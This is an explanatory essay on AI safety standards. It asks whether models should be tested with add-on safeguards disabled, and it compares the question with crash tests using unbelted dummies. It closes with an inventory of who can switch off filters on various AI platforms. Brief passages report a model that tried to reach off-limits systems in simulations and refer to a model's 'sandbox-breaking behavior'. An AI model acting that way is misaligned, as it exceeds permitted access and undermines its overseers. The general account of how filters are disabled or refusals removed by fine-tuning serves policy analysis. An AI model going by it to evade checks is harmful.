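# Should AI safety standards require protection that holds when optional safeguards are disabled?

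## The question and the layers of protection in an AI system

The AI models that run chat assistants can give harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon or working code for a cyberattack. Companies give a model built-in protection by choosing what it learns and training it to decline certain requests. They also put add-on safeguards around it, such as filters, standing instructions and staff who watch for abuse. Someone can remove these safeguards without retraining the model. Anyone writing an AI safety standard must therefore decide whether to cover only the product as sold, with every safeguard running, or also to require a test, and perhaps a pass, with the add-on safeguards off. Car regulators have faced a similar choice in the crash test with unbelted dummies, and several published proposals would bring a similar test to AI.

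### The layers that a harmful request meets

Suppose a chain of garden centres wants a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about plants, pests and products. The chain cannot train a model, so it rents one. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and first made it available. The deployer is the chain, which uses the model in a product and chooses its settings. The user is the shopper who types questions to the assistant. Now suppose a user asks how to make a poisonous gas from products the chain sells.

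An account check may block the request before any program reads it. The chain can require a login and close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and the developer can vet the chain. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, Britain's AI Security Institute uses the term "access safeguards" for measures that keep bad actors out altogether. It distinguishes them from system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other safeguards working over time. Here the chain asks only for an email address, and the request goes through.

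The next layer is an input classifier. A classifier is a separate program that labels inputs or outputs as harmful and can block them. The developer may run one on its own servers, and the chain may add another. The most common arrangement is to block the request and send back a fixed refusal, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a study of safeguards in South-East Asian languages. A shopper who asks which two products must never be stored together may then get the same reply as the would-be poisoner. The study also tested adding a cautionary instruction before the suspect request and passing both to the model. This approach and a clean-up of the finished answer performed best overall.

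If the classifier misses the request, the model receives it together with the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or deployer places before a user's messages. The chain's system prompt tells the assistant to discuss gardening and give no advice on harming people. These instructions sit outside the model, and the chain can delete them in a minute, but they work only because the developer trained the model to rank them above anything the user types. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.99% success rate for the company's flagship model in tests of that ranking. A test without the system prompt removes the chain's rules, so the model's training to follow them gives no protection.

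The model itself may now refuse, because the developer has trained it to decline requests of this sort. A trained refusal and a blocked message look much alike to the shopper, so researchers need a rule for telling them apart. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts a system-level refusal when the system blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. It counts a model-level refusal when the model writes that it declines, which the test detects from stock phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of the reply. None of the open-source models in the benchmark showed any sign of a working safety filter, so any protection they had was built into the model. Jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse, usually target trained refusals.

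A layer of protection beneath refusal is to keep the model from learning how to help. Developers can try to do this by removing dangerous material from its training text. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed material on biology with both peaceful and hostile uses, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data and can weaken or remove built-in protection. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of this training, and their general abilities stayed intact, though they could still use hazardous information supplied in the conversation. However, the AI Security Institute, in *Updates on AISI's work*, describes such filtering in protein models as effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

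Filtering would do little for the garden chain in any case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that filtering can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge of which household products react dangerously with each other is also simple. It appears on warning labels, and an assistant that helps sell those products ought to have it.

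If the model answers, an output classifier can check the text and block it before it reaches the user, even if the request looked innocent. The last layer is the monitor, a person or program that watches use as it happens or afterwards and can raise an alarm or cut off access. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, monitoring mainly detects and escalates problems, so its value depends on someone acting in time. If the alarm comes the next morning, the provider may close the user's account, but the user will already have the model's answer.

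| Layer | Where it sits | Who controls it in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Around the model | Deployer for shoppers, developer for the chain |
| Input and output classifiers | Around the model | Developer, deployer or both |
| System prompt | Around the model | Mainly the deployer |
| Trained refusals | In the model | Developer |
| Choice of training data | In the model | Developer |
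| Monitors | Around the model | Developer and deployer, each for the traffic it sees |

The user controls none of these layers and can only try to get past them with prompts. That would change if the chain had chosen an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The developer's account checks, hosted classifiers and monitors do not come with the download, so the chain would have to supply its own or do without. The chain, or any user who downloaded the same model, could also weaken the trained refusals by fine-tuning.

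Even with a rented model, protections in the model can be hard to separate from protections around it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk. The model has learned this stricter behaviour, but a flag from outside the model triggers it.

### Three versions of the same product

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, observe that the boundary of a safety assessment is relative, because the system examined may be a model alone or an agent that already includes its own guardrails. The garden assistant has three versions to test, and people often confuse them.

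A full-stack test examines the product as deployed, with all its safeguards on. It covers one deployment configuration, which is a particular combination of model, safeguards, settings and permitted users. A good result for the garden chain does not carry over to a bank's own assistant built on the same model. Developers also offer several configurations of their own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to open the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions.

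A baseline test runs the released model with every add-on safeguard removed and only its built-in protection in place. OpenAI runs its benchmark of difficult real-life conversations without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour. It does the same with its jailbreak tests and warns that they measure only one layer of its defences. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI designed the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models.

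A helpful-only model, also called a pre-mitigation model, is a version trained or altered so that it does not refuse. Testers use it to measure what the model can do. It may not exist unless a developer deliberately makes it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because developers may train for refusal and other aims at the same time. The baseline model is not a substitute, because a knowledge test scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Astra scored 55.78% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, and 63.11% when OpenAI counted its refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound.

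Published results do not always make clear which version the testers used. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described models as tested "without guardrails" when those models still refused requests. Bowen and colleagues themselves use "post-mitigation" for both a model with trained refusals and a model behind filters, so they have no separate name for the baseline. Comparisons between companies can also mix configurations. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page compared Astra on some cybersecurity tasks with Anthropic's Mythos rather than the publicly available Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with more classifiers active. A footnote disclosed the choice.

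Some invented figures show how much this can matter. A tester sends each version of the garden assistant 200 requests for help with toxic substances, some of them jailbreaks, and counts the harmful answers.

| Version | Harmful answers out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full stack | 2 | 1% |
| Baseline | 70 | 35% |
| Helpful-only | 180 | 90% |

The chain could fairly advertise the 1% figure, since that is the rate its customers encounter. The rate rises to 35% if the add-on safeguards all fail together, or if another deployer never installs them. The 90% figure measures what the model could do for someone who had bypassed every safeguard, including its training. Trained refusals reduce the number of harmful answers from 180 to 70, and the add-ons reduce it from 70 to 2. If the helpful-only model had been able to produce only four harmful answers, a poor refusal rate would hardly matter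 for this model, though it would be a bad sign for a more capable successor.

Bowen and colleagues ran a small comparison of this kind on models from 2024. They estimated ability from multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused, and willingness from 39 open-ended questions that a classifier had marked unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% for ability, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous questions and o1 with 10 to 15%. If the limit for ability is 60%, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be acceptable as a hosted service. With a limit of 80%, all four models in the study might be fit for release. The example illustrates a method but is weak evidence about the models, since o1's rate represents only about four to six answers. The researchers also tested only publicly available versions, so they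 could not separate trained refusals from the effects of any filters the companies were running.

### What a standard might demand

The least demanding standard would only require measuring the baseline and reporting it. The garden chain, or more likely the developer, would have to publish the 35% or give it to a regulator, but could go on selling. Buyers would learn how much they depend on the add-ons. Even this standard needs a fixed definition of an add-on and a fixed set of test requests, or different developers' results won't be comparable.

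A standard could go further and set a minimum score on the baseline. Suppose it allows harmful answers to at most 10% of the test requests. The garden assistant fails, although as sold it gives harmful answers to only 1%. Someone would have to justify the 10% limit, and the AI Security Institute treats the choice of metrics, and of thresholds for a given level of risk, as an open problem for safeguards generally. Whether a model passes also depends on how many attempts the attacker is assumed to make. In one of its tests, OpenAI counts a success only if the model avoids unsafe help in every one of *n* attacks. A model that withstands 99% of single attempts would, if the attempts were independent, withstand all of a hundred only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100).

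The standard could instead require that the product remain safe when any one safeguard fails. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. This test differs from the baseline because it removes only one layer at a time, and the remaining layers may compensate. Suppose the garden assistant gives 5 harmful answers without its system prompt, 9 without the input classifier and 14 without the output classifier. Trained refusals are a safeguard too, so the tester also puts the helpful-only model behind the full set of add-ons and counts 12. The worst case is 14 out of 200, or 7%, so the product meets the 10% limit that its baseline exceeded. A single-failure rule does not cover safeguards that fail together, as can happen when the developer's classifiers and monitors run on one server and an outage disables them all.

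Supporters of a baseline requirement argue that add-on safeguards fail, lapse or get removed, leaving only the model's own behaviour as protection. Opponents reply that people who use a hosted product never use the model without its safeguards, and that a developer can fix a classifier faster than it can retrain a model. They add that pressure to pass without filters may produce models that refuse legitimate requests. Some also argue that one convincing case for safety is enough, whichever layer it rests on, an objection that Bowen and colleagues report and reject. Both sides could cite OpenAI's simulations without production safeguards, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not describe normal production use. Supporters could argue that a test of the full system might have hidden this difference between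 the models, while opponents could reply that customers do not face these conditions. Much of the disagreement depends on facts about how often safeguards are off in real use and how much protection training can add to a model before it stops being useful.

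## How car and machine standards treat protection that users can switch off

US car regulators have argued about a similar problem since the late 1960s, with seat belts as the optional safeguard. Federal rules had recently required belts in every new car, but only about one motorist in ten wore them. Researchers saw that air bags could help protect the rest. In 1969 the Department of Transportation began looking for protection that would work even if the occupant did nothing.

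### From an option to a compulsory test

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car safety regulator, wrote the idea into its crash protection rule, *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*. The early version, which still appears in the text, gave makers of cars built from January 1972 three options. The first was to meet the crash requirements "by means that require no action by vehicle occupants", and the other two relied on belts and a warning system. The first option didn't specify a technology, so a carmaker could use air bags or automatic belts, which occupants don't have to fasten.

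In 1984, with belt use at 14%, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to provide automatic protection in the outer front seats. The requirement applied to 10% of each maker's cars from September 1986 and to every car from September 1989. A car with air bags had to pass barrier crash tests at up to 30 mph, both with belted dummies and with unbelted ones. Under the rule, the department would withdraw the requirement if, by April 1989, states containing two thirds of the population had passed belt laws that met its conditions. Many states passed belt laws, and belt use reached 59% by 1991, but the department never found that they had met the conditions. Congress then made air bags themselves compulsory.

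Much of this history comes from NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a 1997 request for public comment issued after air bags had killed people.

### Air-bag deaths and the 25 mph limit

An air bag must fill very quickly to cushion an unbelted adult in a 30 mph crash. It pushes hardest as it starts to inflate and can kill someone who is very close to it then. By the end of 1996, air bags had saved more than 1,700 people, almost two thirds of them unbelted. They had also killed 35 young children and 20 adults, mostly in low-speed crashes that left the other occupants with minor injuries or none.

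Senator Dirk Kempthorne asked for an immediate moratorium on the unbelted test, which he believed forced carmakers into a dangerous design. Nearly 70% of Americans now wore belts and 49 states required them, so he thought the government was endangering children and small women to protect adults who broke the law. Two carmakers' associations supported dropping the test. Robert Sanders, whose child had died from an air bag, told the Senate that the standard was not at fault and that carmakers had chosen a dangerous way to meet it. He argued that they could have used a bag that deployed with less power when a child was in the seat, and that General Motors had designed such a system in the 1970s.

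NHTSA conceded that the technology carmakers were using to pass the unbelted test put children at risk, but it pointed out that the standard did not require air bags to deploy with any particular force. It also argued for keeping the test because most if not all cars on the market could meet the injury limits with belts alone. Without the test, a manufacturer could install air bags that protected nobody and still meet the standard.

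The agency accepted that belt use might one day rise far enough to make the test inappropriate, and noted that belt use in Australia had passed 95%. But the national average overstated belt use among the people who needed the protection. Belt use was 68% in state surveys, about 53% in potentially fatal crashes, and only about 37% among the front-seat occupants who died.

NHTSA temporarily let carmakers replace the unbelted crash test with a sled test, which slows the vehicle sharply without a collision. This let them certify weaker air bags quickly. The final rule that followed, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), compared 1998 models with 1996 and 1997 models over their first 27 months on the road. Deaths caused by air bags had fallen from 1.43 to 0.48 per million registered vehicles. Weaker air bags were only part of the reason, since parents had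 also moved children to the back seat.

By April 2000 the agency had confirmed 158 deaths from air bags: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. It estimated that air bags had saved 5,303 people, 72% of them unbelted. Kempthorne was only partly right that law-abiding people were being put at risk to protect the unbelted. All but a few of the 74 older children who died were unrestrained, and the agency knew of only 18 of the 60 drivers who had been wearing their belts properly. Air bags largely endangered the same group they were meant to save, though a child in the front seat had hardly chosen to go without a belt.

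The 2000 rule brought back the unbelted barrier crash and added a small female dummy to the existing mid-sized male one. The main dispute was over the maximum test speed. Carmakers, air-bag suppliers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the National Transportation Safety Board wanted 25 mph. Public Citizen, Consumers Union and other safety groups wanted to return to 30 mph, at which a crash carries 44% more energy. The safety groups had some good evidence. When NHTSA crashed 13 recent models at 30 mph with the male dummy unbelted, 11 passed, which suggested that the old test did not require the old, aggressive air bags. The agency estimated that 248 to 413 more people a year could die if carmakers did only the minimum needed to pass at 25 mph.

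NHTSA still chose 25 mph, largely because the new requirements conflicted. The small female dummy sits with the seat fully forward, so an air bag that protects her at 30 mph has to open especially fast, but a bag has to open gently to be safe for someone leaning against it. Two levels of inflation could help, but a faster first level for the small woman would endanger a child in a minor crash. NHTSA expected better technology to resolve the conflict eventually but did not know when. Until then, given the uncertainty, it preferred to put the people air bags had been killing first.

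The lower speed came with other requirements. Carmakers had to show that the passenger air bag would either switch off for a young child or inflate with little risk, and the gentle-inflation test puts an unbelted child dummy against the instrument panel. The maximum speed for the belted test would later rise from 30 to 35 mph. The agency also set a minimum speed for the unbelted test, partly to keep carmakers from making air bags fire in minor crashes just to pass it. The agency called the 25 mph limit an interim decision, but it was still in force in 2013, when a carmaker asked to avoid the test.

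### A lock in place of the test

A belt interlock stops a car from being driven until the belts are fastened. If this got everyone to wear a belt, the unbelted test would be unnecessary. In the United States, the interlock was formally one way of complying with standard 208 for cars built between August 1973 and August 1975, though people often remember it as a requirement. Most 1974 models had one.

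The seat belt interlock raised belt use for a while. A field study found belt use of 3 to 6% in 1973 models. In 1974 models, which had the interlock, it was 64% in February but fell to 41% by November because systems broke down and drivers learned to defeat them. Only 54% of the owners interviewed said they had not defeated or bypassed theirs. In October 1974 Congress barred the regulator from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a means of compliance, and banned belt buzzers that sounded for longer than eight seconds.

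Congress lifted part of the ban in 2012, allowing the regulator to accept an interlock as a means of compliance but not to require one. That October, BMW petitioned to certify cars using a front-seat interlock instead of the unbelted crash test. It favoured a version that lets an unbelted driver move the car only at low speed, which it thought would annoy customers least. BMW estimated that the change could save hundreds of lives by raising belt use. Designers could also concentrate on belted occupants and leave out the knee bolsters, the padded structures below the dashboard that catch an unbelted person's knees, making each car about 7 pounds (3.2 kg) lighter.

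In August 2013, NHTSA refused BMW's request to let cars with seat-belt interlocks skip the unbelted crash test. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2013), the agency agreed that interlocks could raise belt use but would not assume the gains of the 1970s, since 86% of front-seat occupants already wore belts. BMW had not explained how it would stop owners from disabling the device, or how a regulator could check. A survey had found that support for interlocks was lowest among people who did not always wear belts, the group the device was meant for. Anyone who disabled the interlock and rode unbelted would be in a car that nobody had tested for unbelted occupants. BMW had also supplied no data for its claim that the unbelted test made cars worse for belted occupants, and NHTSA knew of no such effect. Carmakers could still install interlocks, provided their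 cars passed the unbelted test.

The minority who still rode unbelted accounted for a disproportionate share of deaths. In 2011, 52% of the people who died in passenger vehicle crashes were unbelted, although only about 14% of front-seat occupants went without belts the following year. These figures cover only roughly the same population, but they suggest that an unbelted occupant was six or seven times as likely to die as a belted one. Belts themselves explain a factor of about two, since NHTSA estimates that they cut the risk of death by 45% in cars and 60% in light trucks. The rest of the gap suggests that unbelted occupants also have more crashes, or worse ones. By 2023, belt use had risen to about 92%, but about half of those who died were still unbelted.

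### What the unbelted test costs belted occupants

The regulator paid for a test of BMW's claim. In *Evaluation of Belted and Unbelted Safety Requirements*, Hu, Klinich and colleagues (2016), a team from the University of Michigan and General Motors, used computer models of a mid-size General Motors sedan and a mid-size General Motors SUV. For the driver's and front passenger's seats in each vehicle, a program searched for the belt and air-bag settings that gave belted dummies the lowest probability of injury in a 35 mph crash. The program ran one search in which the settings also had to pass the 25 mph unbelted test and another without that requirement.

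In three of the four seats, the best settings were the same with or without the unbelted test. In the SUV's passenger seat, dropping the test cut the predicted probability of injury from 7.6% to 5.8% for the small woman and from 5.8% to 5.0% for the mid-sized man. These gains are smaller than the average difference of three percentage points between the model's predictions for belted dummies in the SUV and real crash tests, although some of that error would presumably affect both designs equally.

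The other design change was to the knee bolsters. Belted dummies hardly touched them in the 35 mph tests, so Hu and colleagues assumed that a carmaker that didn't have to pass the unbelted test would remove the bolsters' energy-absorbing parts. That would save about $3 and 1.3 kg per vehicle.

The researchers then tested both designs in a wider range of crashes. They simulated 55 frontal collisions, at speeds from 15 to 35 mph, with barriers, a pole and other vehicles. They ran each collision for both vehicles, both seats, both dummies and both designs, with belts on and off, for a total of 1,760 simulations. In more than 90% of the belted runs, the predicted risk of head injury was below 10% with either design. The team combined the results with federal records of frontal crashes from 2002 to 2012 to estimate the effect on actual roads.

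Without the unbelted requirement, total injury risk was the same or lower for belted occupants, depending on the statistical method, and higher for unbelted occupants. BMW was therefore right that dropping the requirement could benefit belted occupants, but the study does not establish that it would. Hu and colleagues caution that they modelled only two vehicles, varied the designs within a fairly narrow range and took the crash forces from a third vehicle, a Toyota Venza. On this evidence, the unbelted test adds little to belted occupants' injury risk. The increase might have looked larger in the 1990s, when air bags inflated with the same force for everyone.

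### Driver aids, machine guards and a security certificate

Regulators do not always require protection to hold when a safeguard is switched off. US federal standard 126 requires new cars to have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Manufacturers may provide an off switch, which helps drivers stuck in snow, but the system must normally come back on the next time the car starts. The standard's performance test is run with the system on. The European Union has a similar rule for intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit. Drivers may switch it off, but it comes back on at the next start.

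This approach protects drivers who forget to turn stability control back on, but it does little about a driver who switches it off on every trip. Regulators can accept this partly because a car with stability control off still has brakes and steering that must meet their own standards.

Machine standards start earlier, at the design stage. Under ISO 12100, the international standard on designing safe machinery, designers first remove hazards or reduce them through the design itself, for instance by limiting a moving part's force. They then add guards and other protective devices for the risks that remain, and use warnings and instructions last. The standard's reason for this order is that built-in measures are likely to stay effective, while even a well-designed guard may fail or be bypassed and users may ignore instructions.

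A survey published in 2006 by Germany's industrial accident insurers estimated that workers bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, some permanently and some at times. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on machine guards, says designers should expect this. For example, a worker who cannot set up a machine with the guard closed has a good reason to defeat the interlock. Designers should look for such reasons and remove them where possible, perhaps by adding a slow mode for setup, and make the interlock harder to defeat where an incentive remains.

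Neither machine standard requires a saw to be harmless without its guard, because a saw that can't cut is useless. An AI model that can find software flaws poses a similar problem, because the same ability helps both defenders and attackers. For such hazards, ISO 12100 supports requiring designers to remove as much of the danger as the machine's purpose allows. It gives less support for requiring every product to reach a fixed score with its guards off.

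An example from computer security shows the risk of certifying only the protected configuration. In 1995 the US National Computer Security Center gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating, which required features such as individual logins and records of users' actions. The evaluation covered only a computer with no network connection. Businesses mostly bought the system to use on networks, so the rating, though accurate, did not apply to most customers. A certificate based on a full-stack test can have the same defect, because it also covers only one deployment configuration.

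### How far the car analogy carries over to AI

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, reject the comparison between crash tests and AI tests altogether. They argue that a crash test is useful because a causal theory extends its results to crashes that nobody has staged. Newton's second law implies that a car that withstands a collision at 50 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory for a large neural network. They imagine a talking toy that passes a safety test because every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help". The toy might still answer a request for bomb-making instructions without that word.

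The example about speed is weaker than it seems, because air bags that passed at 30 mph killed children in much slower crashes. An air bag adds energy of its own, and the test dummies were not leaning against it. But the regulators' response supports the larger argument. Once investigators understood that people died because they were too close to the bag, they could test for that by putting a child dummy against the instrument panel. A tester who finds one wording that defeats a model's refusals has no equally good way to predict which other wordings will.

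This is a serious reason to distrust a pass, but it applies to a full-stack test as much as to a baseline test, since classifiers are usually neural networks too. It also matters less when a model fails. In the invented example, the garden assistant gave 70 harmful answers out of 200 in its baseline test, which would prove that the model gives harmful answers without any theory of why. Stanovsky and colleagues would instead require human approval wherever such systems do high-risk work. That may be sensible, but human approval is also an add-on safeguard, and a busy deployer can remove it.

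The analogy's second weakness is that car crashes are usually accidents, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon can look for the model with the fewest safeguards. The average rate at which safeguards are off may therefore be a poor measure of the danger, since one unprotected model could serve a great many such people. The same person may also be willing to attack the built-in protection, so a baseline requirement helps less against a determined attacker than the unbelted test does in a crash. The analogy works better for ordinary lapses, such as when a deployer never installs a classifier, or a casual user asks for something dangerous and gives up at the first refusal.

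Most of the risk of riding unbelted falls on the person who chose it, which is why Kempthorne could appeal to individual responsibility. When someone misuses an AI model, the victims are usually other people who had no say in which safeguards were on. This difference favours requiring protection that holds when optional safeguards are disabled.

The strongest part of the car precedent is the regulator's observation that belts alone could get a car through the test, leaving the air bag unregulated. This point doesn't depend on Newton's laws or on the hazard being passive. Good classifiers can likewise get an AI product through a full-stack test however weak the underlying model is, so a standard meant to assess the model has to test it separately. That argument supports measuring the baseline but doesn't settle what score to require. The 2000 rule suggests two precautions for setting one.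 The regulator required less with the belts off than with them on, and it tested for harm that carmakers might cause in trying to pass. For an AI model, the corresponding harm would be refusing legitimate requests. Hu and colleagues tried to put a figure on the harm to belted occupants, but nobody can yet do the same for AI models. That would require training the same model with and without the requirement and comparing how well each version serves ordinary users.

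## List the safeguards and who can switch each one off

Several companies may control an AI product's optional safeguards, whereas a car's seat belt is controlled by the occupant. Which companies these are depends on how the deployer obtained the model. Anyone who wants to test the product with those safeguards off first needs a list of them and who can switch each one off.

### How to make the inventory

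The list should start with the routes people use to reach the model. The usual ones are the developer's chat app, the developer's programming interface (API) for requests from deployers' software, a cloud company that resells access, and a download of the model's weights (its trained parameters). *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting on safeguards for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

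For each route, every safeguard gets its own row, with answers to five questions:

1. Where does it run? It may be on the developer's servers, a reseller's, the deployer's own, or in the model itself.
2. What is its default state, if the deployer changes nothing?
3. Who can change it? The answer should name a role as well as a company. Microsoft, for instance, notes that most users in a customer's organisation cannot create policies for safeguards, though they can see whether a deployment complies.
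4. Does a change leave a record? Without one, nobody can establish later which safeguards were on when something went wrong.
5. Can the developer see the change? If it can't, its claims about safeguards describe only what it supplied.

Each row also needs a date, and someone should check it against the running product. Microsoft suggests sending a test prompt that the filter should block. If the filter is on, the request returns an error code.

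### The developer's own app, and one model sold as two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 on its chat site, claude.ai, and elsewhere. Its classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, and most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Two other Anthropic models answer the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. When Anthropic introduced these fallbacks in June, it told users whenever another model answered, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported. A full-stack test of Fable on these subjects therefore partly measures Opus, so the inventory should record what happens after a block.

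A user who wants full help with such tasks has to use Claude Mythos 5.2 instead of Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards only on Fable. Anthropic released the first such pair in June, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Mythos as having the safeguards lifted "in some areas". Version 5.1 followed in September. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to a set of US organisations, through trusted-access programmes.

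Mythos is close to a baseline version of Fable in the areas where Anthropic has lifted the safeguards, so a tester could learn a lot about Fable's built-in protection by testing Mythos.

Safeguards can also change between versions without the deployer changing any settings. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but the drop alone can't confirm that, because it could result from fewer false alarms or from more missed dangerous requests. Older versions also remain on sale. In late November, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both products, so each version of each product needs its own rows.

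Anthropic's business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity verification programme, through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities. The tool may well limit what they can do with the model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to inventory because some of its cybersecurity restrictions may be in the model itself, which is trained to respond to high-risk flags. OpenAI planned to loosen these restrictions for its testers and for members of Daybreak Blue. Whoever compiles the inventory has to find out whether approved users get fewer classifiers, a different flag or both, because this determines what a tester must remove to reach the baseline.

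### The programming interface

Suppose the garden chain builds its assistant on Gemini models through Google's API. The deployer can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Google's *Safety settings*, as of 27 October 2026, lists these filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so the chain has to turn on each one it wants in the requests it sends. Google's reason is that the model is safe enough by itself for most uses. If so, Google is already relying on built-in protection, and a chain that accepts the defaults is running something close to the baseline version.

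Deployers cannot switch off some protections. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* (June 2026 version) gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of what these protections cover. Google calls them "built-in", but they may not be part of the model itself. Google's guide for cloud customers, *Safety and content filters* (as of July 2026), lists filters that customers cannot configure, which block child sexual abuse material and some personal information. Only Google can remove these add-on safeguards, so an outside tester would need Google's help to run a true baseline test.

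Filters with similar names can also work differently. The Gemini API's adjustable filters act on the probability that content is harmful, not on how severe the harm would be. The API for Google Cloud customers uses both by default, while the Google Cloud web console uses only probability.

The French developer Mistral AI took another approach with an optional system prompt, four sentences long, that tells the model to avoid harmful content. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* reports that with this prompt its models declined every question in a set of hostile ones. That result applies only to deployers who switch the prompt on in their requests. By 7 July 2026 Mistral had deprecated the prompt and was recommending Custom Guardrails instead. ("Guardrail" is the industry's usual name for a configurable set of safeguards.)

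Mistral AI's guardrails are off until the deployer asks for them. According to the company's *Moderation & Guardrailing* (version of 11 August 2026), the deployer writes the rules into a request or attaches them to an agent, a model set up to carry out tasks with tools. The guardrails check only what goes into the model. The deployer can choose to block requests when the checking service fails; otherwise, they presumably go through unchecked. An inventory of safeguards should therefore record what each one does when it fails.

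### Cloud resellers

OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud have filters on by default that block violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm rated medium or high in either the request or the answer. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, as of 9 December 2025, every customer can change the threshold but needs approval to turn these filters off. The jailbreak detector is also on by default, but any customer can turn it off without approval, so it needs its own row in the list.

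Customers can disable content filtering without approval for some models on Azure. A June 2026 version of Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* says that customers can do this themselves for what Microsoft calls serverless deployments. It also says that the filtering works with only one of the available APIs.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells models through a service called Bedrock, where the deployer starts with no guardrail. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* (January 2026 version) explains that a guardrail applies when a request refers to it. According to its *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from June, the deployer specifies a guardrail in each request or attaches one to an agent.

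An administrator at the chain can make the guardrail harder for colleagues to skip. Since March 2025 Bedrock has been able to reject any request that doesn't use the guardrail the administrator chose, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025). A newer feature applies a guardrail to every request from an account or a whole organisation. It was still in preview in January 2026, and administrators had to set it up separately in each region where they wanted it, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). These controls stop a programmer at the chain from leaving out the guardrail, by accident or on purpose, but the chain's administrator can presumably undo them.

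Monitoring of the same model can also differ between resellers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of 4 November 2026, AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, though some business customers are exempt until the end of the year. Automated classifiers check for abuse, and AWS staff may review what is flagged. AWS does not share the stored requests and answers with Anthropic, and it gives model developers no access to the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic operates the Claude service itself, and its safety systems can flag content for Anthropic to review even when the service runs on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic could therefore see an attack on Microsoft's cloud and miss the same attack on AWS, unless AWS told it.

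### Downloaded weights

A downloaded model is the extreme case, because whoever runs it can switch off every add-on safeguard and also remove the trained refusals. The developer gets no notice and cannot recall the copy.

This changes the meaning of a baseline test. If a provider hosts the model and doesn't offer fine-tuning, users cannot alter the trained refusals that the test measures. For downloaded weights, the result applies only to unaltered copies. The helpful-only model is a better guide to what a determined person could get from altered copies.

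A company that hosts an open-weight model can restore some safeguards, but it may apply fewer than it does to a closed model. For example, AWS keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models.

### The completed inventory

In this table, "Ask" means that the provider's settings documentation does not answer the question. If the deployer chooses a setting in each request, the deployer's own request log is the record to keep.

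| Route and safeguard | Where it runs | Default | Who can change it | Record of changes | Can the developer see it? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
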